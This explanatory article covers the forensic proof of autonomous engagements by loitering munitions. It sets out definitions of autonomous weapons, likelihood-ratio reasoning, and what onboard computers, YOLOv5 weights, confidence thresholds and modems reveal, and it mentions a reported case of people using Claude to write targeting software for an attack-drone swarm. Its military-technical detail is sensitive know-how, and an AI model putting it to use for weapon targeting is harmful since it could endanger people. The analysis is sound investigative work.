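# From autonomy-capable hardware to proof of an autonomous engagement

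## What a claim of an autonomous engagement has to prove

An autonomous engagement is an attack in which a weapon selects a target and applies force to it without a person choosing that target. Machines have been able to do this since at least 1980, when the US Navy put into service the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. Since then, small computers that can recognise vehicles and people in a camera image have become cheap enough to put in an expendable drone, and there have been claims from Libya and Ukraine that such drones picked their own targets. The people who make these claims were seldom present at the launch and often have only the wreckage as evidence.

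In a typical case, a drone dives onto a truck and kills the driver, and investigators find an Nvidia Jetson in the wreckage, a palm-sized computer that can run image-recognition software. By evening a headline says that the drone chose its victim. That may be true, but the same computer would be there if a pilot several kilometres away had watched the video, put a marker on the truck and pressed a button, or if the computer had only been used for navigation. The find suggests that the weapon was autonomy-capable, meaning that it had hardware and software that could select and attack targets, whether or not anyone used them that way. It doesn't show what happened in the last minutes of this flight, which is what the headline is about.

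### The steps of an engagement

Most of the disputed weapons are loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that can search or wait over an area before diving on a target. An attack by one of them has eight steps, and either a person or the machine can perform nearly every step.

| Step | What happens | If a person does it | If the machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The drone leaves with a route, an area or coordinates | A crew decides to attack and sends it off | The autopilot handles take-off, on a person's order |
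| Search | A sensor sweeps the area | An operator steers and watches the video | The autopilot flies a search pattern |
| Detection | Something stands out from the background | The operator notices a shape | Software marks a patch of the image |
| Classification | The shape becomes a truck, a tank or a bus | The operator judges what it is | Software matches it to a target class, a category of object it has learned to detect |
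| Selection | One object becomes the thing to attack | The operator decides | Software applies a rule, such as the best match or the nearest |
| Target lock | The tracker fixes on that one object in the image | The operator places the marker | Software places the marker |
| Terminal guidance | The drone flies into the object | The operator flies it by hand | The tracker steers |
| Detonation | The warhead explodes | The operator triggers it | A fuze triggers it |

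Automation in the last two rows is old and mostly uncontroversial. Heat-seeking missiles have steered themselves onto aircraft since the 1950s. Automatic detection and classification also prove little about whether an engagement was autonomous. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a vision system that points out notable objects to its human operator but cannot act on them. A drone with such a system carries a camera, a processor and a trained recognition model, yet a person still chooses the target. The dispute is nearly always about the selection row, and selection leaves less evidence than any other step. It may be only an operator's brief thought before the click that sets the lock, or a single comparison of two numbers in software.

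Selection also involves more steps than the table suggests. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the procedure that NATO staffs use for planned attacks. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then nominate candidates, check the intelligence and legal status of each, and rank those that remain. Finally, the crew about to fire has to confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. When a target appears unexpectedly, people go through the same steps faster and with less paperwork. A drone can take over only the last part of this sequence. Sari argues that no weapon now in the field could take over all of it, because current weapons lack the computing power, the wider intelligence picture and the ability to judge how far to trust a source.

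So "the weapon chose" always means that the weapon chose from a limited set. Among older weapons, the American HARM missile homes on the emissions of a radar that its crew has already picked. It corrects its own aim, but on Sari's account it selects nothing, because it has no alternatives to choose between. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, flies to an area, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile signals and attacks a match without human approval. People set the category of target and the area, but the Harpy selects the radar. The difference between the two depends on the settings rather than the hardware. A homing missile begins to work like the Harpy if its crew fires it with settings wide enough that the seeker may take any object of a class within a search area.

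### How the definitions draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons (last revised in January 2023), similarly applies the term to a weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

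A third wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Sari, the group's August 2024 draft described an autonomous weapon as one that could "identify, select and engage" a target. By November the text had changed to "identify and/or select"; in May 2025 "identify" was removed, and in December it was restored. Some delegations thought that selecting a target already included identifying it. Others thought these were separate phases and feared that a shorter definition would cover ordinary homing missiles.

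Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's records: noticing that an object is present, confirming that it is the particular object the crew meant, matching it to a stored profile, writing that profile before launch, and deciding that the object is a lawful military target. A manufacturer that says its drone "identifies targets" may mean only that it notices objects, while someone reading a report of a drone strike may well take the phrase to mean that the drone decides which objects are lawful military targets.

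The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed that evening to stop the clock, and the agency report in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement of nearly 130 countries to Saturday, the 5th. Paragraph 25 of the group's report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces, covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

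The key word in the characterisation is "capable". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair read the group's understandings into the record shortly before adoption. The chair said that the whole characterisation depends on capability, not on the purpose a system was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them. This fits poorly with the American text, where "semi-autonomous" depends on what the users intend. A drone that could pick its own targets, but whose makers mean it only for targets an operator has picked, seems semi-autonomous by intention and autonomous by capability. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of agreement on the term as a problem for the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons.

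The definitions differ most clearly when a person picks the place and the machine picks the object. Suppose a commander sends a drone with software trained to find trucks to a vehicle depot, where it hits one of six trucks. This looks autonomous under the ICRC's wording, since no one intervened between the launch and the choice of truck. The commander could answer that the depot was the target and the drone only chose where on it to strike. The American wording supports that answer better, because six trucks at a named depot might well be a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. But one could also argue that the operator selected only a location and a category, not any trucks, which would make the weapon autonomous.

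The Geneva chair was more exact on this point. A system falls outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. It falls inside if they have set a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack. In the depot example, the result depends on what the planners knew. They may have had a fresh photograph and meant those six trucks, or they may have loaded the class "truck" and drawn a boundary without knowing which trucks the system would find there. The flight and the code could be identical in both cases, and only the planning would differ. The same question arises with the Molniya drone that struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

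It is uncertain how much weight the chair's reading carries. It is an understanding placed on record, and Turkey immediately recorded its own, that paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. States also disagree about whether matching objects to a category counts as selection. Sari notes that in 2018 the United Kingdom told the group that Phalanx could detect a target within the limits its controller had set but could not both detect and select one on its own reasoning. By that standard, the drone at the depot did not select a target either.

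A treaty will not settle the wording soon. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, and according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept its 128 member states from opening formal negotiations. Instead, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that by half past three in the morning on the last night, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed from the text on screen. The ICRC regretted the outcome. In August, in its *Working Paper Submitted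 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it had called the draft of paragraph 25 workable and asked states not to narrow it, though it also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Paragraph 25, which is not binding, therefore remains the latest wording that the expert group has agreed.

Investigators face a larger problem that better drafting would not fix, which is that all of these texts classify weapons rather than attacks. Someone could prove that a drone meets paragraph 25 and still not know whether the drone or its pilot picked the truck on the day. Diplomats have a good reason to write about capability, since they want rules that apply before anyone fires. But a reporter who uses their definition to describe a strike is unwittingly describing what the weapon can do instead of what it did.

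### Four claims

Behind the sentence "the drone chose its target" there may stand any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. This component was present.
2. This weapon could select targets.
3. The autonomous mode was active on this flight.
4. The weapon, and not a person, selected what it hit.

The claim that a component was present is modest and often solid, because wreckage can prove it almost by itself. An examiner reads the markings, compares the component with a known sample, and rules out that it came from something else at the scene.

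To say that the weapon could select targets, the examiner needs to know what the computer was used for, which the name of the chip does not show. It may have run navigation software, or a recognition model whose output went only to the operator's screen. To select targets, the weapon must have had a model trained on some target class, a rule for choosing one object, and a connection through which that choice could steer the aircraft. Readable memory, or a bench test of an intact drone of the same version, could show whether it had all three.

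The claim about the mode concerns one flight. A mode is the setting that determines which functions the weapon performs itself and which require a person, and most autonomy-capable drones can fly in more than one. An intact drone from the same batch is useful for showing capability, but it can't show which mode the exploded drone was in. That evidence has to come from the flight itself: an onboard record, a recording at the operator's end, a witness from the crew, or behaviour that only one mode could produce.

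Even a perfect record of a weapon's mode can leave open who selected the target, because makers use words like "autonomous" for quite different functions. In some weapons, the mode may begin only after a person has locked the target, so the machine just flies the last stretch towards it. In others, an operator may be able to override the software's choice and direct the drone at another vehicle. The weapon may also miss. If the software selected a tank but the drone hit a car beside it, the weapon did not select the object it hit. Anyone making the full claim has to identify the moment of selection, connect it to the object that was destroyed, and give a reason for thinking that no person made the choice.

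An attack is harder to classify when an operator was watching and could have called it off. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it. The same seems right for a single attack, because an operator who lets the weapon's choice of target stand has not made that choice. But if the weapon waits for approval before it dives, the person who approves has chosen the target, however little time they took. An investigator who learns that an operator was watching still has to find out whether the weapon needed approval to attack.

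Denials require the same kinds of evidence, because a government or manufacturer that says "a human was in control" is also making a claim about a particular flight. A lack of proof that an autonomous mode was active does not establish that a person chose the target.

### Identifying a material and establishing an activity

Forensic scientists faced this problem long before they examined drones, and their approach also works well here. *A hierarchy of propositions* (Cook et al., 1998) sorts the questions that examiners answer into levels. If police investigating a burglary find glass fragments on a suspect's jacket, the source-level question is whether the glass came from the broken window. The activity-level question is whether the suspect broke the window. The offence-level question, which is above both, is whether the suspect committed the burglary, and that is for the court to decide.

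An examiner can be almost certain about the source of the glass but able to say little about the activity. The suspect may have stood nearby when someone else threw the brick, or brushed against a person who was covered in glass. To infer the act from the fragments, the examiner needs to know things that further chemical analysis of the glass can't show: how many fragments usually land on a person who breaks a window, how long they stay on that kind of cloth, and how often people who haven't broken anything have glass on them.

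A Jetson computer found in a wreck is evidence about source, while "the weapon selected the truck" is a proposition about activity. Connecting the two takes the same kind of everyday knowledge as in the glass example, such as how many drones of this type carry the computer, what crews ordinarily use it for, and how often they let the software choose the target. An analyst who spends a week confirming the exact processor model becomes surer about the source but learns nothing more about the activity. Whether the attack was lawful is a separate question, corresponding to the offence, and establishing whether the weapon chose the target doesn't settle it.

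The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes built this distinction into its guideline for evaluative reporting in 2015. Examiners who follow it do not ask whether a finding is "consistent with" the prosecution's story, because a finding can be consistent with several stories at once. They set out at least two competing propositions and ask how probable the finding would be under each. The comparison of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. For a drone strike it is the probability of the finding if the engagement was autonomous, divided by its probability if a person chose the target. It enters the reasoning like this:

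posterior odds = prior odds × P(finding | autonomous) / P(finding | person chose)

The upright bar means "given that". The prior odds are the odds that the attack was autonomous before taking the finding into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A ratio above 1 favours autonomy, and a ratio below 1 favours a human choice. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Recovering a recognition computer gives a ratio of 1 if every drone of that type carries one. If the prior odds are 1 to 4 and a finding is ten times as probable under autonomy as under a human choice, the posterior odds are 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71 per cent. If the prior odds are 1 to 100, the same finding gives posterior odds of 10 to 100, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

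The formula also shows where the headline went wrong. Nearly every drone that attacks vehicles on its own will have a recognition computer on board, so P(finding | autonomous) is close to 1. The headline confused this with the probability that a drone with such a computer attacked on its own, which may be tiny. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Avoiding it requires checking the denominator, which is how often the same finding turns up when a person chose the target. This number is usually the harder one to get, because it requires data on many ordinary flights that nobody investigated.

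Under the European guideline, the examiner reports the strength of the finding and leaves the prior odds to the court. Drone strikes rarely reach a court, so an analyst or journalist does both, and it helps to record the two separately. Two people may agree that a finding is ten times as probable if the strike was autonomous as if it was not, and still disagree about whether it was autonomous, because one thinks that drone often attacks autonomously and the other thinks it rarely does. An analyst may multiply the ratios for several findings only where each adds something that the others did not already imply, and a recognition computer, its camera and the cable between them are close to one finding.

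The two propositions must also cover every realistic possibility, and the simple fraction leaves out a third one that arises with drones. A drone can lose its operator link and fall onto something that neither a person nor the software selected. The investigator must rule this out before treating evidence against a human choice as evidence that the software chose the target.

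## What recovered hardware and software can show

Most investigations of a drone strike begin with the wreck, and the onboard computer, which runs image recognition or navigation, attracts the most attention. The best-known example, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, is an ordinary commercial product. Its smaller versions contain general processor cores, working memory and a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many small calculations at the same time. Neural networks consist largely of such calculations. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a drone under jamming can't rely on a distant server, so it has to do the computing on board.

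### What the onboard computer does

A Jetson's function depends on the software loaded onto it. It plugs into a carrier board, which connects it to a camera, to storage and usually to the flight controller, the simpler processor that operates the motors and control surfaces. In a drone, it may do one or more of four jobs during a flight.

| Job | What the computer works on | What it puts out | Who selects the target |
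|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain matching | The camera's view of the ground and stored images of the route | An estimate of the drone's position | This job does not involve a target |
| Video processing | Raw camera frames | A steadier or more compressed video stream | The operator who watches the video |
| Holding a lock | A patch of the image that a person has marked | Steering corrections towards that patch | The person who marked it |
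| Searching | Every frame, for objects of certain target classes | Boxes with labels and scores | The software, if it may act on its own result |

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian specialists took apart in 2025, shows how hard it is to tell from components whether a drone uses its camera and computer to navigate or to recognize targets. It has only one satellite navigation module. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the drone's designers had probably given up on satellite navigation because of jamming, and that it presumably compares its camera images with photographs of the terrain. But Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the Jetson computer can also run recognition models on images from the same camera, and an operator could fly the V2U onto a target by hand.

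Holding a lock on a target is the most common of the four jobs in cheap attack drones. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya, a Russian aircraft made of foam and plywood, do this, according to Bondar. The operator marks a target, and the computer follows that moving, high-contrast shape and corrects the flight path, even if the operator link fails. It doesn't classify the shape as a tank or a tractor. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a similar module in another Russian drone. The module digitizes the camera's analogue signal so that the computer can process it, and the pilot only has to bring the drone near the target and capture it in the sight.

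The phrase "image recognition" may refer to navigation. Russian developers say the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, can strike on its own once an operator has determined the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* adds that, according to Russian drone experts, its autopilot relies on stored map data and image recognition. A reader who knew only that the Tyuvik "strikes autonomously" and "uses image recognition" could easily conclude that it picks its own targets.

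The price of a Jetson makes it less likely that the computer only held a lock on a marked target, but does little to show whether it was there for target selection or navigation. Cheap chips can follow a marked patch of pixels, because the task takes little computing. Bondar puts the original price of a Molniya at about $300. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Someone who doubles the price of an expendable aircraft presumably wants something that a simple tracker can't provide. That could be target selection, but it could equally be navigation without satellites, which would be worth the money because a lost drone won't reach its target.

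### Identifying and counting the parts

Identifying a Jetson from its markings is the easy part. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, publishes its results on a portal called War & Sanctions. DroneXL (2026) describes 3D models there that let visitors zoom in on a circuit board and read the manufacturer's name on each chip. Analysts without access to a wreck sometimes work from pictures. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies foreign parts, including image-processing components, from images of downed and dismantled Lancets, another Russian loitering munition.

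Accounts of the V2U's components still differ slightly. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's June 2025 statement, which names the minicomputer as a Leetop A203. Bondar lists a Leetop A603 carrier board. The two may come from different production batches, or someone may have misread a label. The discrepancy doesn't affect any conclusion about target selection, but anyone who uses one V2U as evidence about another has to know that the two were built alike.

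The small Orin modules have no built-in drive for the main program, which is usually stored on a separate card or drive attached to the carrier board. An examiner who recovers the module without that card or drive can identify the hardware model, and perhaps trace the sale, but has little or no software to read.

Bondar used the portal to count the hardware that could support AI in Russian drones. In January 2026 the portal listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons of all kinds. From these, Bondar selected the 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors that came from drones, a total of 705 components. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Swiss companies made over a fifth of the processors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total, though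 about 16 per cent of the sensors. These percentages reflect where the manufacturers are headquartered, not the supply route, which Bondar notes now runs mainly through China.

Bondar's figure of 705 includes every processor that could in theory support AI functions, and its sensor category includes accelerometers and gyroscopes, which a drone needs just to stay level, so it is not a count of the AI computers that Ukraine has found in Russian drones. Nvidia parts are rare in the database. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched it after the update of 13 November 2026 and found that nine of its 6,377 component records listed Nvidia as the manufacturer. Those nine came from systems including the V2U, the Lancet, the Geran-2 (Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone), the S-71M cruise missile and ZALA drones, which are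 used for reconnaissance rather than attack. According to Bondar, ZALA's civilian software analyses video on board to find faults along pipelines or the edges of a flood, then alerts the ground station, so an onboard computer can do detection and classification with no weapon involved.

Bondar writes that the presence of these components "does not by itself confirm operational autonomy". The count doesn't confirm it either, because a record in the database shows only that at least one weapon of a type carried the part, not how many others carried it or what their crews did with it. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) describes the data as a means to identify critical foreign technology and strengthen the measures that keep it from Russia. One specimen with a legible marking may be enough for that purpose, but it can't supply the denominator of a likelihood ratio.

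### Reading the software

An examiner can learn more about how a target was selected from software than from hardware, but only if the software is readable. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard AI because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reconstruct protected software. The computer from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its images and code. Readable software probably comes more often from hurried or experimental projects than from mature ones, so it may not be representative of a whole fleet.

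Stored terrain images are the easiest evidence to interpret. If the drive holds overhead images of a strip of land leading to the attack site, someone prepared the drone for that route, and it could navigate along it by sight. The images may also show how precisely the planners had specified the destination. But they don't show whether a person or a program picked the target at the end, because the drone would need them to find its way in either case.

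A stored picture of one particular vehicle or building in a munition's memory would be evidence that the target was chosen before the final approach and from outside the weapon. Bondar describes an attack chain in which a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, the target is selected there, and the station passes coordinates and selected imagery to the Lancet. An inventory that lists only "images" would not distinguish such a picture from other stored images.

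A neural network's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds to an image. An examiner can use them to work out how many classes of object the network was trained to detect, even if the developers deleted the class names. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available network for detecting objects. For each candidate box, YOLOv5 calculates four numbers for the box's position and size, one score for whether it contains an object, and one score for each class. The standard design considers three candidate boxes at each grid position, so a network with C classes has 3 × (5 + C) outputs per position in its final layer. The public version has 80 classes and therefore 255 outputs. If an examiner found 33 outputs instead, the network would have six classes.

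Bondar writes that the V2U's network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". But a standard YOLOv5 does classify objects, and its output includes a score for each class. Either Bondar's description is imprecise or the drone runs something other than a standard YOLOv5. The weights file would show which is true.

An examiner with the weights can also run the network on test photographs and measure what it detects, at what size and in what light. Such tests can prove that the network recognises trucks from the air, but not that it ran on the flight in question or that its results went anywhere except an operator's screen. Operators often use networks of this sort. CSIS reports that automatic recognition lets Ukrainian drones lock on to targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the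 best conditions, while people still decide whether to engage.

The list of class names gives limited evidence of the drone's purpose. The 80 public classes include "person", "car", "bus" and "truck", so a developer who copied the standard network would have a drone that detects people, even without intending it to attack them. A class that isn't on the public list, such as a propane tank, is stronger evidence, because somebody had to collect and label pictures of propane tanks. Even an added class may have some purpose other than attack, though. V2Us carry coloured markings on their wings, and Bondar infers that they may use them to recognise each other in flight. Software that did this might well have a class for "V2U" without being meant to attack other V2Us. The list shows what the network can tell apart, but a separate rule determines which classes the drone may attack and in what order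 of preference.

The program also has a confidence threshold, the score below which it ignores a detection. YOLOv5 calculates the score by multiplying the score for "there is an object here" by the score for the class. For example, invented values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which would pass a threshold of 0.6 but fail one of 0.75. The threshold may tend to be lower where an operator can dismiss false alarms and higher where the drone acts alone, but a careless developer may never have changed the default. What the threshold controls matters more than its value. If passing it starts the dive, the examiner has found the point where software could choose a target, but if passing it only draws a box on a screen, the threshold has little to do with selection.

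To find out whether the drone could attack without an operator's confirmation, someone has to read the program code and follow a detection from the neural network to the flight controller. In one design, the program stores the candidate target and waits for the operator to confirm it. In another, it passes the highest-scoring detection straight to the tracker, and the drone dives. Many programs could contain both routes, with a setting that selects one or a timer that switches between them some seconds after link loss. Code can therefore prove the second of the claims about a strike, that the weapon could select targets. But when the code contains both routes, it doesn't show which one the drone followed in a particular strike.

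A function found in recovered code may never have been used. Bondar reports that software recovered from V2Us pointed to logistics or courier versions that were still in development. Software can also exist without a weapon. In September 2026, The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* reported on a Russian group that had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes that software as selecting targets and detonating without a human in the loop. If that description is right, the group deliberately created software with no confirmation step, which is good evidence of intent but not evidence that any drone has attacked anyone.

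### Weapons that leave no room for a person

Code usually shows only what is possible, but a drone's design can sometimes establish what happened even without a record of the flight. If a drone has no receiver of any kind and its program cannot accept instructions after launch, nobody could have chosen a target during the flight. If the code can start a dive only after passing a detection to the tracker, a deliberate dive must have followed that sequence.

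Some Russian drones may fit this description. V2Us from late 2025 had no modem, and in July 2026 TechRadar reported on a Molniya with a camera, an onboard computer and no visible control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, thought the find pointed to navigation and targeting without an operator. His reading is sensible, but each step needs checking. Investigators need to establish that the drone carried no receiver, since one could have burnt, been thrown clear or been hidden in the airframe. They also need to show that the code came from the drone that struck or from one running the same version.

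The largest gap is between showing that no person intervened after launch and showing that no person chose the target. An old-fashioned cruise missile with fixed coordinates also accepts no instructions after launch, but a person has chosen its target. The examiner therefore has to check what the code does at the end of the flight. If the drone dives at a stored position, or at the object that best matches a stored photograph of one building, somebody on the ground chose the target. If it dives at whatever its detector identifies as a truck, the drone selects the target. The Zaporizhzhia attacks are as hard to classify as the strike on the vehicle depot, because investigators believe that an operator programmed a flight towards a specific gas station and the drone then picked an object there.

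The examiner also has to rule out an accidental crash. If the drone hit the only truck in a large field, and its software had a class for trucks, an accident is unlikely. In a full truck park, a falling drone would probably hit a truck anyway, so the match between the class list and the damage is much weaker evidence against an accident.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one type of drone carried out 1,000 strikes. The weapon selected the target in 100 of them and a person did in the other 900, so before anyone examines a given wreck, the probability of an autonomous engagement is 10 per cent. All 100 drones that selected their own targets carried a recognition module. So did 720 of the others, or 80 per cent, because crews also used it for navigation and holding a lock.

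An investigator finds the module in a wreck. That could have happened in 820 of the strikes, 100 of which were autonomous, so the find raises the probability that this strike was autonomous from 10 per cent to 100 / 820, or about 12 per cent. The likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.80 = 1.25 gives the same answer, turning odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 1.25 to 9.

The investigator then makes another finding, which is 20 times as probable if the weapon selected the target as if a person did. The odds become 1.25 × 20 to 9, or 25 to 9, and the probability rises to about 74 per cent. The module contributes little to this result, because the new finding alone would have raised the probability to 69 per cent.

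The 80 per cent figure is the most open to dispute. If only 10 per cent of the drones with human-chosen targets carried the module, its likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise from 10 to about 53 per cent. A part can therefore be strong evidence if it is rare in drones whose targets people choose. The ratio also depends on how precisely the investigator describes the part. "A computer that can process images" fits every mass-produced Molniya, since they all hold target locks, so its ratio is close to 1. The narrower "a Jetson Orin in a Molniya" might have a higher ratio, but nobody has published the figures that would settle this.

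Multiplying 1.25 by 20 is legitimate only if the second finding adds something that the module did not already imply. The exact rule for two findings, A and B, is:

P(A and B | autonomous) / P(A and B | person chose) = [P(A | autonomous) / P(A | person chose)] × [P(B | A, autonomous) / P(B | A, person chose)]

The last bracket uses the probability of B given A. The ordinary ratio for B can replace it only if A and B are independent under each proposition. That is, finding A doesn't change the chance of finding B among autonomous strikes, or among strikes where a person chose. Here, the ratio of 20 must hold among drones that carry the module. If the further finding is software that runs only on that module, a ratio calculated over all drones would count the module twice.

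Treating parts that always come together as independent evidence can greatly overstate the probability. Suppose that the module always comes with the same carrier board, camera, memory chip and six other parts, and that an analyst gives each of the ten a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Multiplied together, these ratios make about 9.3, which would raise the probability from 10 to 51 per cent. But any one of the parts guarantees the other nine, so the ten together have a ratio of only 1.25, and the probability should rise to just 12 per cent.

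Reports can depend on each other in the same way. Hubina, Militarnyi and Calibre Defence all drew on the Ukrainian agency's June 2025 publication, which described the V2U's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets". Their three articles therefore don't independently confirm that capability, and repeating the agency's statement doesn't make it evidence about a particular attack.

### When the module is missing

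People also make the opposite mistake when an examiner finds no AI module and a spokesman concludes that a person must have been in control. In the example, that conclusion would be correct, but only because of the invented assumption that every weapon that selects targets carries the module. Under that assumption, all 100 autonomous strikes involved a drone with the module, so a wreck without one could only come from the 180 strikes in which a person chose the target and the module was absent.

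If 95 of the 100 autonomous strikes use a weapon with the module instead, finding the module still gives a probability of autonomy of about 12 per cent. But a wreck without it could now come from any of 5 autonomous strikes or 180 others, so the probability of autonomy is about 3 per cent. It would be 20 per cent if autonomous strikes were as common as other strikes. A missing module therefore makes autonomy less likely, but how much less depends on how many other ways there are to build a weapon that selects targets.

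Bondar notes that advanced algorithms can run without a GPU, though usually more slowly or less well. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small sets of images so that the models will run on cheap chips with limited power. Such a chip may look unremarkable to an examiner looking for a Jetson. Target selection also doesn't require a neural network. A tracker that follows the moving shape with the most contrast could start from the most conspicuous shape in view instead of from an operator's marker. That would be a crude and dangerous way to choose a target, but it would need very little hardware.

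Some weapons select targets without using images. The Ukrainian agency reported in August 2026 that Russia had begun to install passive radar seekers, which detect a radar's own transmissions, on Geran-2 drones so that they could find and engage air defence systems and radar stations. As with the older HARM and Harpy, the crew's settings determine whether the drone selects its target. Even when it does, an inventory of AI processors would not show it.

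Software updates cause a different problem because they change what a weapon can do without changing its parts. Ukrainian developers sell recognition and guidance as separate modules that fit many aircraft, and they retrain and upgrade their models as the battlefield changes. Bondar describes Mushtra-E, a system from the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt that automatically retrains a drone's neural networks and returns the new version to service. A board that held a lock on a target in June could search for targets in October. An analyst therefore can't clear a type of drone by examining one captured specimen, because the findings apply only to that specimen and the software it had at the time.

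The part may also have been on the drone but lost before investigators examined the wreck. A V2U's warhead of about 3 kilograms can scatter or destroy a small circuit board, and soldiers or souvenir hunters may take parts before investigators arrive. A part's absence from the War & Sanctions portal is even weaker evidence that the drone lacked it. The database that Bondar used covers foreign components, so a Russian-made processor might not appear in it.

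A missing computer does sometimes support the conclusion that people were in control. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions, large Russian drones for reconnaissance and strikes, found none of the advanced onboard computing that image recognition usually needs. Bondar concludes that the Orion is in practice a conventionally piloted aircraft. This is convincing largely because the manufacturer describes a workstation from which an operator runs the mission, and presents its AI as help for that operator. Without such evidence of an operator, the absence of a computer such as a Jetson would leave the question open.

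## Evidence about the link between operator and weapon

An operator link is any channel by which a person can see through or steer the weapon in flight. If a drone had no such link when its target came into view, nobody could have chosen that target during the flight. A working link is the most direct evidence that a person could have chosen the target, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test in which a pilot for the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics placed a cursor on a moving car, lifted his hands from the controller while the drone dived, and took back control just before impact. The link worked throughout, even while software steered the drone. The pilot chose that target, but the founder of another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, told the newspaper that its drones can attack soldiers whom the software has picked, while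 a remote pilot can still abort. An investigator who found a working link in one of those drones could well be wrong to conclude that a person had chosen the target.

### Parts of a link in the wreckage

To choose a target while a drone is in flight, a person needs a view of the target and a way to send instructions. The drone therefore normally carries a camera, a video transmitter, a command receiver, and at least one antenna. A modem combines a transmitter and a receiver. The view can also come from another source. When a Ukrainian crew attacked a building at Borysivka in 2025, a second drone filmed the impact. A crew with that kind of view could in principle direct a weapon that sent back no video.

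Finding a modem in a drone doesn't prove that anyone could steer it. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* summarises a study by the telecoms software company Enea of about 30 drones used in the war in Ukraine. In late 2023, Russian long-range drones carried 4G modems with local SIM cards, but used them only to report their position, so that the operators could see where Ukraine had shot them down. By early 2024 some drones were also sending video through such modems, and later that year some were receiving commands. A modem could therefore have let a person track the drone, watch its video or fly it. To find out which, an examiner has to check whether the modem connects to the camera and the flight controller, and whether the software accepts steering commands from it.

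A wreck can also contain both an onboard computer and a modem. Defensemirror's *Ukraine Discovers Russian Drone Using Mobile Internet for Control* (2025) describes a Russian drone with both an AI computer and modems for LTE, the standard behind 4G. According to NextGen Defense, its two modems and camera let operators watch live video and redirect the drone in flight. Someone might have called this drone autonomous from the computer alone or remotely piloted from the modems alone.

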